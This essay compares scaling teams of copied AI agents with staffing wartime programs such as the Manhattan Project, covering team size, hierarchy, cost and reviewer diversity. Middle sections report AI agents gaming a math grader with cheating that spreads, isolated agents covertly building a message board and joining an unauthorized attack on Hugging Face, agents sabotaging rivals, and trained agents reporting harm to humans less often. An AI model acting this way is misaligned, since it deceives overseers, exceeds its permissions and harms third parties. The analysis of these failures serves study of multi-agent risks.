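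Dochkina's largest teams show how much the choice of task matters. Quality did not change significantly when a team grew from 64 agents to 256, with scores between 0.958 and 0.967. These were the simplest tasks in the study, and the scores were already near the maximum. About 45 percent of the agents in the largest team chose to do nothing. Zhan and colleagues found gains up to 1,024 agents because they used programs so large that even the biggest team left nearly half the tests unpassed. They also tested whether the software worked, whereas Dochkina's grader judged a written answer, which can read well without being a good plan.

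Simply naming a leader does not seem to help much. In its game experiment, Anthropic instructed some teams to treat one agent as chief executive and take assignments from it, gave others a list of specialist teams to form, and gave the rest only general instructions to work together. It found little difference among the three. But the games were all so poor that the experiment could have missed a benefit that would appear on a task the models could do.

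Training in an organization may matter more than being assigned a role in one. Zarov and colleagues ran their organizations with two models that had not trained for it, and both the models' scores fell on 12 of 16 benchmarks. The model that had trained in organizations improved on 12 of the 16, though not on the coding benchmarks. As training went on, the agents acting as chief executives in software projects hired more team leaders, whose share of hires rose from about 1 percent to 11 percent. The share of projects with a review by another agent rose from 40 to 67 percent. The share of initial plans that divided the work by component fell from 71 to 36 percent, while the share with separate stages for building, testing and reviewing rose from 22 to 49 percent.

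Some of the same habits appeared in Microsoft's agent teams without a leader or special training. In teams of 128, agents began choosing reviewers who had worked on similar problems. In the team of 1,024, several agents specialized in combining other agents' code, and a worker could contact a few of them and give the job to whichever answered first. Zhan and colleagues drew these examples from records of the agents' work and did not test whether the habits caused the higher scores.

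A named authority is most clearly useful when instructions conflict. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without mentioning the others. One person deciding on a language would have prevented the dispute that followed. The agents soon assumed someone was deliberately obstructing them, so they locked one another out of accounts and wrote programs to shut down their rivals' work. Agents running Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of 120 runs, but most runs with the two oldest models ended by force or never settled.

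### Many agents making the same choice

Copies of a model that receive the same instructions tend to do the same thing. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 each created a separate version of the code and gave it the same name. In another experiment, where agents could build anything they thought impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

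The habit becomes dangerous when agents share a scarce resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A single agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but because the whole team did it, nearly all the work stopped.

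Inspection also weakens when reviewers reason alike. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one serious fault in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same fault one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they reason identically, all three will miss it one time in ten, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. Real agents fall between these extremes, because chance and earlier work make even copies differ a little. People can also come close to making identical mistakes, as they did before the 1967 Apollo 1 fire.

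Managers can create some of the missing variety. OpenAI's staff gave groups of agents different versions of the Navier-Stokes problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to differ more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all run the same model. These differences would help only if they led the agents to make different mistakes. Two models from different companies could still repeat the same false claim because both were trained on the same books and websites.

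### Cheating that spreads

A team of agents can lose its standards quickly. Clark reports in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472* that Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical problems, from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. The instructions forbade cheating. An automatic grader checked each solution, and every one that passed went into a shared library so that other agents could learn from it.

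The agents correctly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. One agent then discovered that it could fool the grader by changing the meaning of some notation. The trick spread to other agents through the library, and within 27 minutes the team had used it to get solutions to the other 34 problems accepted. The rate of accepted solutions almost doubled, from 39 an hour to 76. Anyone who judged the agents by output alone would have thought they were getting better at mathematics, even though they had stopped solving the problems.

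Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated. Nine used the trick readily, and five resisted at first but gave in when they saw others taking all the problems. Another 24 refused and protested, and the remaining 62 never noticed. The objectors outnumbered the cheats but couldn't stop them, because they had no way to remove a false solution from the library and nobody was reading the reports they sent to the organizers.

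This was one run, and the researchers had not designed it to test cheating. A study with ties to Harvard, which Newsroom America reported in November 2026, gives stronger evidence of what makes cheating spread. Among AI coding agents that had seen a colleague's shortcut accepted, 94 percent broke the rules, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only legitimate work.

The rate was lower at DeepMind, where 14 of the 38 agents that knew about the trick (37 percent) used it. The models and tasks were different, so the rates need not match. In both cases, though, an agent's conduct depended heavily on what it saw others doing, so testing one agent alone would have been a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave.

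Keeping agents apart should limit the spread of bad habits and keep their answers independent, but only if the separation works, which has to be checked. Imas and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a storage area they could all reach and turned it into a message board, where they exchanged 70,000 messages and developed false beliefs about how the test would grade them. About 700 of them then joined an unauthorized attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few weeks earlier, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had used a German website to share answers and ways around their restrictions, although they were allowed only to read the internet. Clark reports that researchers found 18,000 of their posts.

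Supervisors also need agents to report problems, and training agents to work as a team may make them less likely to do so. Zarov and colleagues placed their agents in situations where other agents were planning something harmful, such as a cyberattack. Throughout training, the agents almost always refused to take part, and at least 99 percent of those asked to sign a falsified safety report would not sign it. But in two of the three situations, they became less likely to report the problem to a human. The training rewarded the organization for its results but never rewarded anyone for reporting to people outside it. Zarov and colleagues suspect this caused the decline and plan to test whether rewarding such reports would reverse it.

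## Hiring people and copying AI agents compared

A program that keeps hiring people must eventually accept weaker candidates or take strong ones away from other work. A laboratory that copies an AI model doesn't have to lower its standards, because the ten-thousandth copy is as capable as the first. But the copies all have the same weaknesses, and each uses computing power that could have gone to something else.

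### Recruits and copies

The decline in ability may extend well beyond crash programs. Research has become less productive over the long run, which some economists take as a sign that ideas are getting harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that much of this decline in productivity occurred because the average ability of researchers fell substantially as the profession grew. They infer the fall in ability from earnings data and a model of how people choose careers. Earnings measure ability only indirectly, so the estimated size of the fall depends heavily on the model.

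In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a post about whether AI could cause very rapid progress, the post's author asked readers to imagine a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented AI researcher. A company that hires more engineers draws from a limited pool, so later hires will tend to be worse than Ava, while her copies would be just as good as she is. The copies would start with the same ideas and training, but the author expected them to learn new things, as engineers do. A critic agreed that the first few copies would be worth having, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory".

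Copying could also be much faster than hiring. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers a scenario in which AI systems match experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems. One leading developer's computers could then do the work of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. Once AI did all the research, efficiency improvements at the current pace could expand this workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. These figures are hypothetical, because today's systems still fail at some research tasks that experienced people can complete.

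Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so a developer that runs more agents may have less left to test their ideas. This resembles the drain of scientists from other wartime work, although Chan and colleagues do not make that comparison. But the developer itself bears much of the loss, so it has more reason to notice.

Choosing a single model also concentrates the risk of a bad choice. Suppose one job candidate in ten has a dangerous gap in knowledge that interviews don't reveal. A program that hires 1,000 people will have about 100 with the gap and 900 who might notice the consequences. If one AI model in ten has the same gap, a laboratory that picks a model at random and runs 1,000 copies will have either no copies with the gap or 1,000, although the average is also 100.

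The laboratory can choose much more carefully, though. Trying out 1,000 recruits for a week each would take 1,000 weeks of testing, while testing one model for 100 weeks would take a tenth of that and examine it far more thoroughly than any recruit. The laboratory could also replace every copy at once if it found a fault later. This reasoning rests on arithmetic, and no experiment has confirmed it. It also assumes that a model's behavior in tests predicts what thousands of copies will do together, which is doubtful given how cheating spread among Google DeepMind's agents.

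A laboratory could copy whole teams of AI agents at once. Oppenheimer also hired whole university groups, but each had to leave its old work behind. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a company run by AI could copy a successful small team and set it to work on a thousand projects at the same time. It could also copy managers, and so supervise its workers much more closely. This is speculation about companies that do not exist yet. A team can also succeed partly by luck, and the company would then be copying a team that is not as good as its record suggests.

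### Competence, coordination and team size

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why companies can become less efficient as they grow. They cannot replicate good managers and unusual talents, and communication becomes more complicated. Copying AI agents could remove the first problem but not the second.

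Imas and colleagues built an economic model that treats these problems separately. Competence is skill at particular tasks, such as coding or writing, and it sets how much each worker produces in a team of a given size. Coordination is the ability to work well with others, and it determines how output per worker changes as the team grows. In their main example,

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

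where *m* is the number of workers, *L* is their competence and *y* is their average coordination. The middle term represents the benefit of dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last term combines what workers gain from building on one another's work with what they lose by having to keep track of more colleagues. If *y* is below 1, the losses are larger and grow with the team.

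Output per worker peaks where adding another person brings as much benefit as cost. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives 1.75/(1 + m)² = (1 − y)/(1 + m), so the best size is

m = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

The best team size is 1.75/0.25 − 1, or 6, when coordination is 0.75, the value Imas and colleagues give their human specialists. It rises to 16.5 when coordination is 0.90. Competence does not appear in the formula, so doubling it would double every team's output without changing the best size. By this formula, a laboratory whose new model does twice as well on single-agent tests would have no reason to put more agents in each team.

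The best size maximizes output per worker, which may not be a program's goal. By the same formula, a team of 100 with coordination of 0.75 produces about 65 percent as much per worker as a team of six, but nearly 11 times as much in total. A program with a deadline and plenty of money might reasonably accept the lower output per worker. Splitting the 100 workers into teams of six would produce about 54 percent more than one large team, but only if the teams could work separately, which the builders of a Moon rocket could not do because its parts had to fit together.

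If coordination rises above 1, output per worker keeps increasing no matter how large the team gets. Imas and colleagues think AI agents might reach this point because copies can share a goal and pass on their complete working notes, while people forget details and have their own careers to consider. Current systems seem well short of it. The researchers cite a 2025 study in which teams of agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of their tasks, and other work suggesting that adding agents yields roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer.

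The paper also acknowledges that its formula is somewhat arbitrary and that its results are not forecasts. The value of 0.75 is illustrative and was not measured in any real workforce. The model is therefore more useful for separating the effects of skill and teamwork than for deciding how many agents to run.

Even agents that cooperate perfectly have to do some tasks one after another. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's output. No number of engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulation of the factory, would let more engineers work at once.

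Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, a program of copied agents could have the opposite problem to the Manhattan Project, with plenty of able workers but not enough useful work for them to do at once. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to find out when extra agents stop helping. Microsoft's tests with up to 1,024 agents came close to this, but the agents were rebuilding an existing program, not trying to discover something new.

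### Fixed procedures for agents

At Oak Ridge, fixed procedures let newly trained operators run machines that physicists had developed. A laboratory that can copy its most capable model has less need to make up for a lack of skill, but fixed procedures can still save money and make results more consistent.

*FAOPs* (2026) proposes sorting the steps in an agent's instructions by whether they need an AI model. Ordinary code can look up a database record more cheaply than a model can, and does it the same way every time. The model would handle only the remaining steps, such as planning. It could also write new procedures, but they would have to meet four sets of requirements before anyone used them. This approach would turn most of a calutron operator's job into code, and a model might handle the problems that operators passed to their supervisors.

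*Agon* (2026) describes a system that applies fixed procedures to research, with a "factory" each for ideas, proposals, experiments and papers. In each factory, one agent produces work and another criticizes it. The factories use standard instructions, so the system can start many projects without new instructions for each one. The difficult part is deciding which projects to continue.

Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that fixed roles for agents would soon disappear, as developers trained models to decide how many agents to start and how to divide the work. The prediction makes sense for unfamiliar tasks but is less convincing for steps that never change, because there is no benefit in letting agents do those steps differently.

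### Hierarchy when experts can be copied

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), the economist Luis Garicano explained hierarchy as a way to save experts' time. In his theory, ordinary workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists. This arrangement is useful when it is hard to tell in advance who can solve a problem. Otherwise, each problem could go straight to the right person.

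In a hypothetical example, a worker faces 100 problems a week and can solve 90 of them. An expert can solve each of the other ten in 15 minutes, which takes her two and a half hours a week per worker. In a 40-hour week she can support 16 workers, and together they solve 1,600 problems. Working alone, she would solve only 160. Teaching all the workers everything she knows would be wasteful, because each would need it for only one problem in ten.

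*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to this theory. Companies in the model use computing power to create as many agents as they can pay for, all with the same knowledge. If the agents know only as much as ordinary workers, they take over routine work and the most knowledgeable people help them with harder problems. If the agents know as much as the experts, they help the least knowledgeable people, and some former experts move into routine work. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so people remain the bottleneck when the two work together.

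Because computing costs money, a laboratory can save by keeping its most expensive AI model for the problems that require it. If computing were free and every worker were an AI agent, each problem could go straight to a copy of the best model, and nobody would need a hierarchy to save experts' time. The argument for reserving the expensive model extends Garicano's to a case that neither he nor Ide and Talamàs analyzed.

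People who can judge the agents' work may also remain scarce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling rapidly, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and experience. If that is right, Garicano's theory still applies to the people at the top of the hierarchy. Agents should answer the questions they can and send human experts only those that need their expertise.

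A hierarchy can also bring together workers who know different things. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), a second worker adds value by solving problems the first could not, or by combining both workers' knowledge, even if neither is better overall. The same analysis could apply to two different AI models. An agent that passes a problem to an identical copy gains much less, although a fresh attempt sometimes succeeds. A lead agent may still be useful for settling disputes and combining results, but those are different reasons for a hierarchy.

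### Pairing a cheap model with an expensive one

A laboratory can apply Garicano's idea by using a cheap model for routine steps and a stronger one to plan and check the work. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents spend a limited budget sensibly, assigns different models prices from 1 to 8 and makes asking a person for help the most expensive option. An agent does best by using the cheap option when it is good enough and moving to a more expensive one only when necessary.

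This example uses that price ratio, but the other numbers are invented. A job has 100 routine steps, which cost $1 each with the cheap model and $8 each with the strong one. Planning the job costs $40 and always requires the strong model. Checking a step costs $2. The cheap model gets ten steps wrong, and the strong model finds all ten and redoes them correctly.

| | Strong model does everything | Cheap model works, strong model plans and checks |
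|---|---|---|
| Planning | $40 | $40 |
| Doing 100 steps | $800 | $100 |
| Checking 100 steps | | $200 |
| Redoing 10 steps | | $80 |
| Total | $840 | $420 |

Using both models halves the cost. The saving depends more on the price of checking than on the cheap model's accuracy. With checks at $2, the cheap model could get as many as 62 of the 100 steps wrong before the combination became more expensive. But if checking a step cost as much as doing it, the total would rise to $1,020, even with only ten mistakes. This arrangement therefore suits work that is easy to check, such as a proof a computer can verify, better than work that someone has to repeat in full to judge.

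Missed errors can also wipe out the saving. If the strong model finds only nine of the ten mistakes, redoing those nine costs $72 and the total falls to $412. That is $428 less than using the strong model throughout, but one bad step remains. That step might cost a few dollars to correct in a draft report, but it could cost far more than the whole job in a spacecraft.

A model with a low price can also be expensive to use. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks involving conflicts with other agents. GPT-5.6 Luna was the cheapest, at $0.72 per solved task. Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $39.54 per solved task, about 55 times as much, and ran out of its allotted steps in 89.2 percent of rounds. Weaker models often spent much of their effort on repetitive reasoning that made no progress. A laboratory should therefore compare models by the cost of finished, correct work.

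### Shared knowledge and shared blind spots

New copies of an AI agent can start with everything the other agents have recorded, including code and experimental results, so they do not need months to learn the job. Trammell adds that they presumably won't leave to start a competing company. If so, turnover would be much less of a problem than it was at Hanford.

But Trammell considers the similarity of today's agents a severe limitation. He writes that a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr together. Einstein and Bohr disagreed about the theory for years, and a hundred copies of either man would probably have disagreed less.

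Imas and colleagues use a model to show how a mixed team can beat more capable individuals. In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. The model penalizes weakness in either skill, so each has a competence of only 1.8 alone. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 in each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 at both tasks would beat any of these people individually, but a team of its copies would have a competence of only 3. If both teams coordinated equally well, the mixed human team would produce more.

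Differences between reviewers are just as useful for checking work. Suppose a model and all its copies find the same 80 percent of the faults in a design. Two reviewers who each find 60 percent, and who miss faults independently, would together find 84 percent. One of those reviewers working with the model would find 92 percent, if their misses were also independent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that using AI to check AI can create false confidence because both may have the same blind spots.

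Human programs do not get this benefit automatically, as the nuclear physicists at Los Alamos found when they needed British help with the physics of moving fluids. *Ingredients for creating disruptive research teams* includes Los Alamos among seven case studies and concludes that teams benefit from excellent researchers who think differently. The author informally chose teams that had been unusually successful. Failed teams may have been just as varied, so the study cannot show how much variety helped.

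Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to train AI teams that are more varied than human ones, since models are easier to change than people. That would considerably weaken the case for mixed human teams. Until developers can do this reliably, a laboratory has good reason to give some of the checking to people or to a different model, even if its main model is better on average.

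### The Manhattan Project as a model for AI

People often compare AI development with the Manhattan Project, but they rarely discuss the quality of the project's later recruits. Chan and colleagues mention the Manhattan Project and Apollo to show how much AI companies are spending, which is more than the two programs combined as a share of the U.S. economy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the bomb in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* as an example of how scientists' doubts can give way to a consensus that leads to a government program. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* does raise questions about the staff, security and infrastructure that a program on that scale would need.

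In Audioboom's *Jack Burnham, Manhattan Project Lessons for AI and US-China Talent Competition* (2025), the policy analyst Jack Burnham argues that China sees the Manhattan Project as a lesson in using international talent, because the United States recruited physicists who had fled Nazi Germany. That is a reasonable argument for welcoming foreign scientists, but it concerns a small number of exceptional people and does not explain how the project managed the hundreds of thousands it hired later.

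Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges* is more skeptical, arguing that some comparisons between AI laboratories and the Manhattan Project fail for technical reasons. It calls for repairing the norms of AI research instead of building a "super project". Another reason for caution is that AI agents can be copied, whereas nobody could duplicate Oppenheimer or a trained calutron operator. No published work seems to use either program's staffing records to predict how teams of copied agents will perform, so the parallels remain untested.

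The comparison is more direct for the people who build data centers. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* uses the wartime Army engineers, who built whole cities in under two years, as a model for building AI infrastructure. Construction workers were also the largest group in the Manhattan Project at its peak. A laboratory that can start another thousand agents in an afternoon still has to find and hire electricians individually.
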